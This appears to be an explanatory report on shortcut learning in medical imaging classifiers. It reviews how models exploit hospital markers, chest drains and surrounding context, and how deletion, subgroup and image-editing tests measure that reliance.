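# Shortcut learning in medical imaging: reliance on surrounding context and unstable predictions when context size changes

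## What lesion, context and shortcut mean

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to reach the right answer through a cue that isn't reliably linked to what the model is meant to detect. In medical imaging, the cue often lies outside the lesion, the area of abnormal tissue that a doctor would examine. It might be a tube beside a collapsed lung or a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray. A model that relies on such cues can score very well on test images from the hospital that supplied its training data and do much worse on images from elsewhere. A related fault is that some models change their diagnosis when the image shows more or less of the area around the lesion, even though the lesion is the same.

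*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that researchers use "shortcut", "spurious correlation", "confounder" and "Clever Hans behaviour" for the same underlying problem, often without defining the term they use. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand speech but was reading people's faces.

### From pixels to a diagnosis

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and returns a probability. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026), an encoder f turns the image x into a list of numbers, z = f(x), and a small classification head C turns that list into a probability, p = C(z). The chest X-ray network in *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) reduces an image of 512 × 512 pixels to 1,024 numbers before the head is applied.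 It averages each feature over all positions in the image, so the list doesn't explicitly record whether a feature came from the lung or from the margin of the film.

To turn a predicted probability p into a diagnosis, someone has to choose a threshold t and call the image positive when p exceeds t. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) built networks that separate melanoma from ordinary moles. They used a threshold of 50% when they checked accuracy, but 20.9% on one set of clinic photographs, because at that lower threshold the model caught about as many melanomas as dermatologists did. A lesion with a predicted probability of 25% would be classified as a melanoma at the 20.9% threshold but as a mole at the 50% threshold.

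During training, an algorithm adjusts the encoder and the head until the probabilities agree with the labels on the training images. The label usually applies to the whole image, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and doesn't mark where the disease is. The model can therefore learn to use any pattern of pixels that brings the probabilities closer to the labels, wherever it is in the image. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the pictures by position, which matched the training labels as well as shape did.

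### Region of interest and context

The region of interest is the part of the image that holds the finding or organ on which the diagnosis should be based. Context is everything else in the image. People have to choose the boundary between the two, which is hard. Sourget and colleagues took the lungs as the region of interest in chest X-rays and cut them out in two ways, once along their precise outline and once with a rectangular box. The heart lies outside the outline but largely inside the box, so the choice matters a good deal if one of the diagnoses is an enlarged heart. Fluid around the lungs collects in the pleural space, at their edge, so some of it may remain visible after the lungs are masked out.

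Context size is how far the visible image extends beyond the region of interest. *Does context matter in digital pathology?* (Tomaszewska, Sperkowski and Biecek, 2024) uses patches of lymph-node tissue 96 pixels wide whose label depends on the central 32 × 32 square. Context size in that paper is the width of the visible band around the square, so it ranges from 0 to (96 − 32)/2 = 32 pixels. Other groups measure context in micrometres or as a share of image width, and converting between these measures requires knowing the magnification. To shrink the context, Tomaszewska and colleagues covered the outermost pixels with a black border and left the central square unchanged. This is context restriction in the strict sense, unlike cropping an image and enlarging what remains, which also magnifies the lesion.

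### Measuring performance

The usual score is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a random diseased case scores above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is a perfect ranking. Unlike the AUC, recall, which clinicians call sensitivity, depends on a threshold. It is the share of diseased cases that the model finds. With the full context in view, one of the networks that Tomaszewska and colleagues tested, a ResNet18, had an AUC of 0.948 but a recall of 0.775, so it missed more than a fifth of the tumour patches. If a change to the images lowered every probability by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same, but recall could fall sharply.

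The source of the test images also matters. Developers normally test on a random part of their own collection, set aside for that purpose. External validation means testing on data from hospitals or devices that supplied no training data, and the results tend to be worse. *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care*, a review article, cites an earlier review in which 81% of published external validations in radiology showed a decline, about a quarter of them by 0.10 or more in AUC. A shortcut can cause such a decline, but so can differences in patients or labelling habits.

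### Shortcut, overfitting and distribution shift

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. They sort decision rules into nested groups according to the data on which they work. Some rules fail even on the training images. Others work on the training images but fail on held-out images from the same source, which is overfitting, because the model has fitted peculiarities of its training examples. A shortcut works on both sets and fails only when the data differ systematically from the training set. The intended rule works on all three kinds of data. In the star-and-moon problem, a network could succeed by using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and testing on similar pictures could not distinguish these rules. When the researchers moved the shapes to other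 corners, the network's performance fell to random guessing.

So a held-out test set catches overfitting and is blind to shortcuts.

Distribution shift is a change in the data, not the model, between training and use, and it can break the correlation behind a shortcut. Müller and Berens illustrate it with a two-by-two table of two labels that go together during training but no longer do at test time. In one of their experiments, the labels are fluid around the lungs and the patient's sex. A model that partly relies on sex to predict fluid does well until the relation reverses. The shift then exposes a reliance that was already there. Worse performance after a shift is not by itself evidence of a shortcut, because a shift can also hurt a model that has none, for instance when a new scanner produces blurrier images.

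*Navigating Shortcuts* defines shortcuts slightly differently. It calls an input feature relevant to a task if people intend the model to use it, and it calls any correlation between the label and other features spurious. A shortcut occurs when the model bases its decision on a spurious correlation, whether or not anything fails as a result. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds are found on water more often) from correlations that arise in collecting the data (only the waterbird photographs carry a signature). This distinction is arguably more useful for medical validation than the definition is. A correlation that arises from one hospital's data collection will probably not recur at the next hospital, so external validation has a fair chance of exposing it, but a correlation that holds in every hospital can go undetected.

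In this report, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the development data but fails when conditions change, because it is not tied to the disease. Both definitions depend partly on human judgement. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

### Three kinds of context

The surroundings of a lesion can contain at least three different kinds of things, which lists of shortcuts often fail to distinguish. *Beyond Classification* (2026), for example, lists anatomical context as a clinically irrelevant cue, along with scanner artefacts and image borders.

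One kind of context is tissue that carries information about the disease. *CytoFormer* (2026), which describes a model that identifies cell types in stained tissue, compares crops of the same cells at 28, 56, 112 and 224 micrometres, all resized to 224 pixels. The macro-F1 scores, which average over cell types and penalise both missed and false calls, were 79.1, 83.3, 82.5 and 77.1. The drop at the widest crop is weak evidence about context, because the nucleus is no longer sharp at that scale. The rise from 28 to 56 micrometres is stronger evidence, because the model did better even though the cell occupied fewer pixels, so the neighbouring tissue must have helped. For instance, cells in supporting tissue and in the lining of blood vessels are hard to tell apart by the nucleus alone.

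Objects that accompany a disease or its treatment are a separate category. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) mentions chest drains in X-rays and the ink marks that surgeons leave on skin. Their connection with illness is real but indirect, since they appear because a doctor suspected a disease or had already begun to treat it.

Images also carry traces of how they were made, such as the hospital, the make of scanner, or the letter that marks left or right on a film. These traces can be obvious. In FIVES, a collection of retinal photographs, the size and position of the visible disc of retina differ between disease groups, according to *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026). When the researchers standardised the field of view, which mostly changed its outer boundary, every pretrained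 image classifier they tested lost accuracy. They acknowledge that the experiment does not isolate any single cue. Two other retinal collections showed weaker differences and no comparably large loss.

Traces of the imaging process can appear on the lesion as well as in its context. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) adds faint noise to images to imitate the effect of devices and scanning protocols, and small squares to imitate hospital tags and treatment devices. A square can sit in a corner, but scanner noise generally covers the lesion too, so cropping cannot remove it. Context and shortcuts therefore overlap, but neither includes all of the other.

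### Hard cases

In a pneumothorax, air enters the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung collapses. Doctors often insert a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. The drain is therefore a strong hint that the patient has or had a pneumothorax, and Sourget and colleagues cite two earlier studies that show its effect on classifiers. The drain is a harmful shortcut for a tool meant to alert an emergency department to untreated cases, because the patients who most need the alert don't have one yet. If a researcher wants to find past cases in an archive, the drain is fair evidence. It is useless for checking whether the lung has re-expanded, since every patient under review has one. Hospitals everywhere drain collapsed lungs, so external validation alone might well miss this shortcut.

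Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and ophthalmologists mainly examine the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. But the nerve fibres spread across the retina in a layer, and *Deep learning on fundus images detects glaucoma beyond the optic disc* (Hemelings, Elen and colleagues, 2021) calls defects in that layer a typical indicator of the disease. *Precision Medicine in Glaucoma*, a review, lists thinning of the layer among the signs ophthalmologists look for. A model that detects glaucoma from fibre loss outside the disc is therefore using damage from the disease itself, and any fault would lie in drawing the region of interest too small.

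The answer changes if the product is supposed to report the cup-to-disc ratio, a measurement of the disc that compares the height of its hollow (the cup) with the height of the whole disc. Hemelings and colleagues found that a network could partly estimate this ratio with the disc hidden, probably from the fibre layer. Such an estimate would be wrong wherever the fibre layer doesn't match the ratio, as in a healthy eye with a naturally large cup.

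Tomaszewska and colleagues used lymph-node patches from PatchCamelyon, a public data set. Its page, *PatchCamelyon (PCam)* by Veeling, says that a patch is labelled positive if its central 32 × 32 square contains at least one pixel of tumour, and that tumour in the outer region does not affect the label. If the tumour lies only in the outer region and the model predicts "tumour", the prediction therefore counts as a false positive. Tomaszewska and colleagues suggest that some of the errors they saw may have arisen this way, and they call the behaviour understandable because the model had not been instructed to use only the centre.

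Whether relying on nearby tumour matters depends on the task. At this magnification a pixel covers roughly one micrometre, so the model misplaces the tumour by about 30 micrometres at most. That is accurate enough to detect whether the lymph node contains cancer, but if a pathologist wants a map of the tumour's edge, nearby tumour is a shortcut. It predicts tumour in the centre for most patches, presumably because tumours grow in clumps, but fails at the border that the map should show.

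### Reliance and instability

Reliance on context and instability are easy to confuse. A model relies on context if its output depends on information from the surroundings. It is unstable if its output for the same patient changes with the framing, even though no change in the evidence justifies a different output.

The results of Hemelings and colleagues come close to showing reliance on context without instability. They trained separate models on retinal photographs with the disc and a growing area around it covered, so the models had only context to use. The AUC stayed at about 0.88 whether the cover took up 30% or 60% of the image radius. However, this result is an average over 2,643 test images and compares different models, so predictions for individual eyes may well have changed. *Order-Aware 2.5D Multiple Instance Learning for Preoperative MRI-Based Perineural Invasion Risk Assessment*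 (2026) reports an AUC of 0.759, close to the original value, after shifting the crop around liver tumours by up to 10 millimetres without retraining. This AUC also doesn't show how many patients' predictions changed.

A hypothetical model that uses only a hospital tag in the corner of the image would be a pure case of shortcut learning. It would give the same answer for every crop that kept the tag, but its answers would be clinically worthless.

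Instability without reliance on context is better documented. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) shrank everyday photographs, placed them on a black canvas and moved them by one pixel. This changed the top prediction 19% of the time in a DenseNet121, an architecture that both Sourget and colleagues and Tomaszewska and colleagues use. The canvas stayed black, so it offered no evidence about the object. The networks chose among a thousand categories, many of them similar, so we should not expect the same percentage for a yes-or-no diagnosis. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that modern networks still struggle with small, realistic shifts.

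When Young and colleagues rotated and mirrored photographs of skin lesions and altered their brightness and contrast, 16 of 101 lesions in one clinic set received inconsistent labels. Mirroring or brightening a photograph removes none of the surrounding skin, so a diagnosis that changes after cropping or adding a black border does not by itself show that the model was using the removed tissue.

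## Cues outside the lesion that models have used

The presence of a cue in an image doesn't prove that a model uses it. In 2024, a team led by Dartmouth Health, a hospital group in New Hampshire, trained small networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans, habits that nobody can see in a knee. The team used over 25,000 X-rays, according to Medical Economics (2024), and Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* attributes such results to cues such as differences in X-ray equipment and the markers of clinical sites. The team's attempts to remove these cues helped only marginally, because the networks picked up others. Equipment and site may not explain the whole result, since a knee X-ray probably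 also reveals something about age, sex and weight, which are related to drinking.

Health Imaging quotes the researchers as cautioning that a network's ability to detect variables such as the scanner's make "merely establishes potential". A network trained to find arthritis might ignore the scanner's make. To show that a model does use a cue, researchers test it at another hospital or on patients for whom the cue doesn't help, or they edit the image so that only the cue or only the disease changes.

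### Performance at another hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai in New York, and Indiana University's network. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. A DenseNet121 trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

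Despite that gap, the same network did better at Indiana than networks trained on NIH alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai alone (0.756). All three estimates are rough, since Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. But a large drop in performance between hospitals doesn't mean that a model is worse than other models at the new hospital.

The researchers then drew five training groups, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospital systems.

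| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was unrelated to pneumonia, the network did equally well on images from the two hospital systems and on images from Indiana. As the link between hospital and pneumonia grew stronger, the network did better on images from the two systems but not on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures have margins of error of about 0.09 either way, so it isn't clear how much worse the network became there.

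Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right especially influenced its predictions, but it didn't need them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the corners would not have hidden the hospital.

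The same problem was extreme in COVID-19 research because several groups took their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a training set of this kind, with 408 positive X-rays from published figures and websites and negative ones from the NIH collection of 112,120. Their networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

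The researchers also tested explanations for the gap other than shortcut learning. Simpler models showed the same gap, so the size of the network didn't explain it. "Positive" might also have meant different things in the two collections, because published figures tend to show visible disease while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. The researchers relabelled the Spanish images so that only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive, and the gap remained.

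Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found an even larger drop. A network trained on COVIDx, a public collection, had an AUC of 1.00 on COVIDx's own test images and between 0.57 and 0.61 on three outside collections. For comparison, they trained a network on positive and negative patients from the same hospitals over the same months. Its AUC was 0.78 on its own test images and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere.

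To find out what was wrong with COVIDx, researchers trained networks to detect changes in contrast or sharpness, using normal X-rays of which half had been altered. These detectors had learned nothing about COVID-19, yet they separated COVIDx's positive images from its negative ones with AUCs of 0.81 for contrast and 0.84 for sharpness. On the three outside collections, their AUCs were close to 0.5. This is good evidence that the cue was available in COVIDx, though it doesn't prove that the COVID-19 network used it. Contrast and sharpness, like scanner noise, affect the lungs as well as the margins.

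Some cues carried over to the new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found the same difference in patient positioning between positive and negative images in both of their data sets. In images from new hospitals, networks could also recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. Shortcuts may therefore also explain some of the performance that remained on the images from Spain. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the original performance came from real signs of disease, which is plausible, but they inferred this rather than measured it.

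### Performance where the cue is no help

Zech and colleagues noted that chest drains often appear in NIH images labelled as pneumothorax. For a cue like this, which is found at every hospital, researchers can compare patients who have a pneumothorax but no drain with patients who have neither.

The comparison requires someone to record which images show a drain. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) lists all fourteen of the NIH collection's labels, and none is for medical devices. Two other large American collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, have a label for "support devices", but it doesn't distinguish chest drains from other devices.

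Even with the right labels, a lower score among patients without a drain would be hard to interpret. Doctors tend to drain large pneumothoraces and watch small ones, so the undrained cases are probably harder to see. But a working drain shrinks the pneumothorax, which makes some treated cases subtle too. A fair comparison would match the two groups on pneumothorax size.

The pneumonia study allows a similar test with the hospital as the cue. Knowing the hospital can't help a network rank patients who all come from the same hospital. The network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test images, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images.

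The pooled AUC was so high because about nine in ten of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, while about eight in ten of the others came from NIH. So in nearly three-quarters of the pairs used to calculate the AUC, the pneumonia image was from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. A rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets all of these pairs right, and it had an AUC of 0.861.

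A learned shortcut may not explain the whole difference. A network trained only on Mount Sinai images could not have learned to use the hospital to predict pneumonia, yet it had an AUC of 0.862 on the pooled images, compared with 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.717 at NIH. Perhaps Mount Sinai's patients looked sicker, since most of its X-rays came from portable scanners used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

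Images from a single hospital can still differ in other cues. Within Mount Sinai, a network correctly separated ward X-rays from emergency department X-rays in all 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white inverted. The researchers discovered this only when they later looked through the images by hand, which matters because a subgroup test can only check for a cue that somebody has already thought of.

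### Edited images

Editing an image is closer to a controlled experiment, because it changes only one thing and keeps the patient the same. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The network's predicted log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one. The log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so a fall of 5.63 divides the odds by about 280. This would lower a predicted probability of 99% to about 26%.

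A network might react to any rectangle pasted into an X-ray, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. No random swap lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the marker did, and their p-value implies that only four raised the negative image's score as much. In another test, they moved the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where they tend to be in the positive images, and the log odds rose by 6.57.

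These results show convincingly that the network responded to markers and positioning. But they come from individual images, so we can't tell from them how many diagnoses in the whole test set depended on either cue. The same design would work for ink marks on skin, since a doctor can photograph a mole before and after drawing around it. Sourget and colleagues blacked out the lungs, which is a much less precise edit because it removes every sign in the region at once.

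Researchers don't always know in advance which cue to edit, so some use an algorithm to look for it. *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis* tested one such method on an easy target, a planted cue. The study added the word PNEUMONIA to the top left corner of every abnormal X-ray and trained a model on the resulting dataset. When the algorithm altered normal X-rays to add evidence of abnormality, it changed only that corner. When DeGrave and colleagues used a generative network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, it changed the markers and image borders, but it also made the lungs more opaque, as a real infection can. These changes show which differences a model could exploit, but not how much each one affects the model's predictions.

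### RoentMod: adding a disease to a normal chest

RoentMod instead leaves the known cues alone and adds a disease to a chest X-ray. The user supplies the X-ray and a short text prompt such as "right upper lobe mass", and the program adds noise to the image, then uses the prompt to guide the noise's removal. It combines two existing generators, Stable Diffusion and RoentGen (a version of Stable Diffusion trained on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR), and needs no further training.

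Cooke and colleagues first had a radiologist and a radiology resident check 800 images edited with RoentMod. The two judged about 93% of the images realistic. For six diseases, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of the images. RoentMod added emphysema (76%) and lung nodules (70%) less reliably, so the researchers dropped both.

They then took X-rays with no findings, added one of the six diseases to each, and compared existing models' scores before and after. A model that recognises a hernia by its appearance should give an image the same hernia score after someone adds fluid around the lungs. Because models use the probability scale differently, the researchers converted each score into a percentile of that model's scores for the entire collection.

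In all four models tested, scores for one disease changed when other diseases were present. ElixrB, a foundation model (a large model pretrained for many uses), was the most affected. Its scores for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 percentile points when other diseases were added. Ark+, another foundation model, was the least affected overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every other disease by 20 to 58 points. The other two were DenseNet121 networks from a public library, and the one trained only on NIH images was less affected than the one trained on several collections. The researchers conclude that the models treat signs of any disease as evidence for every disease.

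There are at least three reasons to be careful with that conclusion. First, RoentMod often adds more than the user asked for. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images meant to show fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of those meant to show other diseases, so a model that raised its score for an enlarged heart was often correct. This objection is weaker for hernia, which has little to do with fluid in the lungs.

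Some diseases also occur together. Heart failure often causes both an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, so a doctor who sees one has good reason to look harder for the other. Whether a model should do the same depends on whether its score is meant to describe what is visible or estimate what the patient has.

Finally, the editing itself may leave traces. Zhang and colleagues ran their detectors on 943 normal chest X-rays generated by RoentGen and 1,000 real ones. The contrast detector had an AUC of 0.05, so it separated the two groups almost perfectly but in reverse order. RoentMod starts from a real X-ray, so its images may differ less, and Cooke and colleagues found no major change in the distribution of pixel intensities. But they acknowledge that changes invisible to human readers could affect the test. If a model raises all its scores because an image looks processed, the result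 would resemble a shortcut based on disease. Running normal X-rays through the editor with a prompt for a normal chest would help separate these explanations.

The experiment also covers only one kind of cue, so it doesn't show whether these models use drains, markers or the identity of the hospital. The researchers then trained a network with edited images, which largely removed the effect.

### Hospital signatures in current encoders

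Most of the hospital and marker cases above involve networks from 2023 or earlier. Many developers now train only a small classifier on top of a foundation model's encoder, so if the encoder captures information that identifies the source hospital, that information can carry over to every product built on it.

In pathology, model features still carry signatures of the medical centre, which come from staining and other laboratory differences. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong et al., 2025) tested ten public encoders and found that the medical centre was easier to predict from their features than the tissue source or cancer type. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the accuracy of predicting the centre was 93% to 99% for nine of the ten.

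De Jong and colleagues also proposed a robustness index, which measures whether biology or the medical centre dominates an encoder's features. According to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), the index is high when slides of the same cancer from different hospitals lie close together in the feature space, and low when slides of different cancers from the same hospital do. Only one of the ten encoders, Virchow2, scored above 1, the point at which biology outweighs the centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also cites a later analysis of 20 encoders by Kömen and colleagues, in which scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and no encoder was fully robust. The two sets of scores appear to use different scales, so they can't be compared directly. Encoders trained on more data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.692).

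An encoder's features can contain a hospital signature that a classifier ignores. De Jong and colleagues also examined the errors that classifiers made with these features, and found that they were specifically attributable to images of other cancer types from the same medical centre. This is much better evidence that the signature affects diagnoses than its presence in the features alone.

The evidence for radiology is less clear. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) examined seven encoders on CheXpert and four on MIMIC-CXR, but they looked for traces of sex, age and race, not of the hospital or scanner. They applied thirteen detection methods, three of which gave false positives on synthetic data with no shortcut. Of the other ten, three to five detected sex in the CheXpert features, depending on the encoder, and two or three did so in MIMIC-CXR. Agreement between methods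 was no stronger for age and race. Zech and colleagues reported near-perfect recognition of hospitals, but they used a network trained for that purpose, so their result doesn't show how prominent the hospital is in the features of a current radiology encoder.

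## Can models diagnose when the lesion is hidden?

The deletion test doesn't require researchers to suspect a particular shortcut in advance, as they must before swapping a marker or comparing patients with and without a drain. Researchers cover the region of interest, usually with black pixels, and check whether the model can still tell diseased patients from healthy ones. If it can, the information must be coming from somewhere else, and they can then look for the source.

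Researchers can run the test in two ways. They can cover the region in both the training and test images and train a new model on what is left, in which case a good score means that the rest of the image contains information about the diagnosis. They can also take a model trained on complete images and cover the region only when they test it. A good score then means that this particular model can use the surroundings to make the diagnosis.

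### Skin lesions behind a black box

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, trained networks to separate melanoma from two harmless growths, moles and seborrhoeic keratoses. They used 2,594 close-up photographs from the ISIC Archive, a public collection, and prepared four versions of each:

- the complete image
- the image with the lesion blacked out along its outline
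- the image with a black box over the lesion
- the image with a box at least 250 pixels wide and high, which covers about 70% of a picture 299 pixels across.

They trained and tested separate networks on each version, repeating this for ten random splits of the images. In a harder test, they trained on all the ISIC images and tested on 872 photographs from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. A follow-up paper, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020), lists the AUCs.

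| What the network could see | AUC on ISIC | AUC when trained on ISIC and tested on the Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Complete image | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Skin and a black silhouette of the lesion | 0.773 | 0.723 |
| Skin around a black box | 0.771 | 0.713 |
| Skin around a box covering about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.715 |

As a check, the researchers also trained and tested a network on completely black images, and its AUC was 0.50.

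Bissoto and colleagues point out that even the networks with the largest box did better than 157 German dermatologists, who had an AUC of 0.67 in another study. This comparison is less alarming than it sounds, because the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images from the archive and presumably hadn't first studied well over a thousand labelled examples from it, as the networks had. Their low score mostly reflects how hard it is to diagnose a mole from a single photograph.

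The researchers also tried the opposite experiment, giving networks only maps of five signs that dermatologists look for. These networks did worse than networks that saw only the skin around the lesion. Adding the maps to complete images didn't help either. The maps were fairly coarse, which may be part of the reason. Similarly, *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset* (2020) found that masks preserving the lesion's shape gave no better accuracy than hiding the lesion.

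### From a hidden lesion to a shortcut

It is tempting to conclude from the table that skin cancer models use shortcuts. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The cover removes all the evidence on which the diagnosis should be based.
2. The model still does better than chance.
3. The information it uses instead isn't tied to the disease, so it would fail under other conditions.
4. A model trained on complete images uses the same information.

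The networks clearly did better than chance, since the AUCs varied little between runs and black images gave an AUC of 0.50. The other three premises are much less well supported.

### What the cover gives away

A black silhouette hides the lesion's colour and texture but keeps its outline, and melanomas tend to be larger and more irregular than harmless growths. A box hides the outline, but its size still depends on the size of the lesion. Even the largest box reveals something about the lesion's size and position, because Bissoto and colleagues centred it on the lesion and enlarged it when the lesion needed more room.

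In the follow-up, Bissoto and colleagues tested how much the cover alone helps networks diagnose. They replaced everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images, so every patient had the same background and the networks could use little except the silhouette or the box. On ISIC, the AUC was 0.727 with the silhouette, 0.670 with the box and 0.598 with the largest box.

The silhouette alone therefore accounts for most of the 0.773 in the table, and an irregular border is a legitimate sign of melanoma. The largest box accounts for less. With that box, the AUC rose from 0.598 to 0.711 when the real skin was visible, so the skin or something on it must have helped.

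In the Atlas results, by contrast, the largest box had an AUC of 0.641 on the plain background and 0.715 with the real skin. In 2019, the researchers took the 0.715 as a sign that the two collections might share the same bias. But a black square on a plain background accounted for about two-thirds of the margin above chance, and the simplest explanation is that melanomas are larger in both collections.

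With chest X-rays, the main worry is that the cover leaves relevant organs visible. Sourget and colleagues used 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, with labels for five conditions: an enlarged heart, pneumonia, pneumothorax, fluid around the lungs (effusion) and atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. They prepared five versions of each image:

- the complete image
- the lungs blacked out along their outline
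- the lungs blacked out with a rectangular box
- only the lungs visible, cut out along their outline
- only the box visible.

They trained separate networks on each version and tested each network on all of them. When the training and test versions matched, the AUC for effusion was between 0.85 and 0.93 for all five versions. The networks trained with the whole box hidden had their lowest AUC, 0.74, for pneumonia.

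Hiding only the lungs leaves the heart and perhaps some fluid visible, so a model could legitimately diagnose an enlarged heart or an effusion. This is a much weaker explanation for the results with the box, which hides most of the heart and of the space where fluid collects. The AUC for effusion was still at least 0.85 with the box, so visible organs are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The box might also leak information through its size. A large effusion turns the lower part of the lung white, and the program that outlined the lungs may sometimes have stopped at the fluid. If so, the box would tend to be shorter for patients with an effusion. Repeating the plain-background experiment on these X-rays would show how much information the box's size gives away.

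### Is the remaining information a shortcut?

If the surroundings do contain information about the diagnosis, some of it could come from the patient's general condition rather than from a quirk of data collection. To estimate how much, Sourget and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on only the patient's year of birth, the patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back. Its AUC was 0.77 for an enlarged heart, 0.72 for effusion, 0.71 for atelectasis, 0.70 for pneumothorax and 0.60 for pneumonia.

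The networks trained without lungs did better than this for every condition, so they must have used more than those three facts. But the shoulders, bones and soft tissue in an X-ray can also reflect a patient's weight and frailty, and medical devices can indicate past illness. The researchers applied SHAP to networks trained on complete images. This method covers patches of an image to estimate how much each contributes to the prediction. For an enlarged heart, it highlighted the heart itself in one image and a pacemaker in another. Patients with pacemakers tend to have heart disease at other hospitals too, so this cue might well remain predictive in external validation. More suspiciously, in images without lungs, SHAP also highlighted parts of the film's edge for no apparent medical reason.

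If the networks trained without lungs rely on quirks of PadChest, they should do badly on X-rays from elsewhere. When Sourget and colleagues tested them on 22,004 X-rays from the NIH collection, the networks' AUCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.63, compared with 0.56 to 0.72 for networks trained on complete images.

This is weaker evidence of shortcuts than it seems. Even networks trained only on the lungs or the box around them didn't do much better (0.51 to 0.67). The test images were also complete, so a network trained without lungs had to handle both a new hospital and lungs, which it had never seen. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

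Bissoto and colleagues searched both collections of skin images by hand for the cues and recorded seven artefacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink marks and patches stuck to the skin. None was more than modestly correlated with malignancy. The networks may have combined several weak cues, but the researchers think it more likely that the networks picked up differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see. The researchers also accept that the skin around a lesion may contain legitimate information, a possibility the 2019 paper had called unlikely. Sun damage would be one example.

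Another test is whether a doctor can diagnose the covered images. Sourget and colleagues gave a radiology resident with five years' experience 75 X-rays, three for each combination of condition and version. In the images without lungs, he found only 2 of the 35 conditions present. Both were in images that hid the lungs along their outline, and one was an enlarged heart, which was still visible.

This suggests that the networks were using information that radiologists don't normally use, but that information wasn't necessarily spurious. The networks had trained on tens of thousands of lungless X-rays, while the resident had practised on ten images. He also found the complete images difficult, partly because nobody told him the direction of the beam, so his result on lungless images is hard to interpret unless it is compared with his result on complete ones.

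### Does a normally trained model use it?

A network trained on images with the lungs hidden can only use the rest of the image. A network trained on full images might rely on the lungs alone. Results from networks trained on covered images, including those in the skin table, therefore show whether the uncovered part contains diagnostic information, but not whether a normally trained model uses it.

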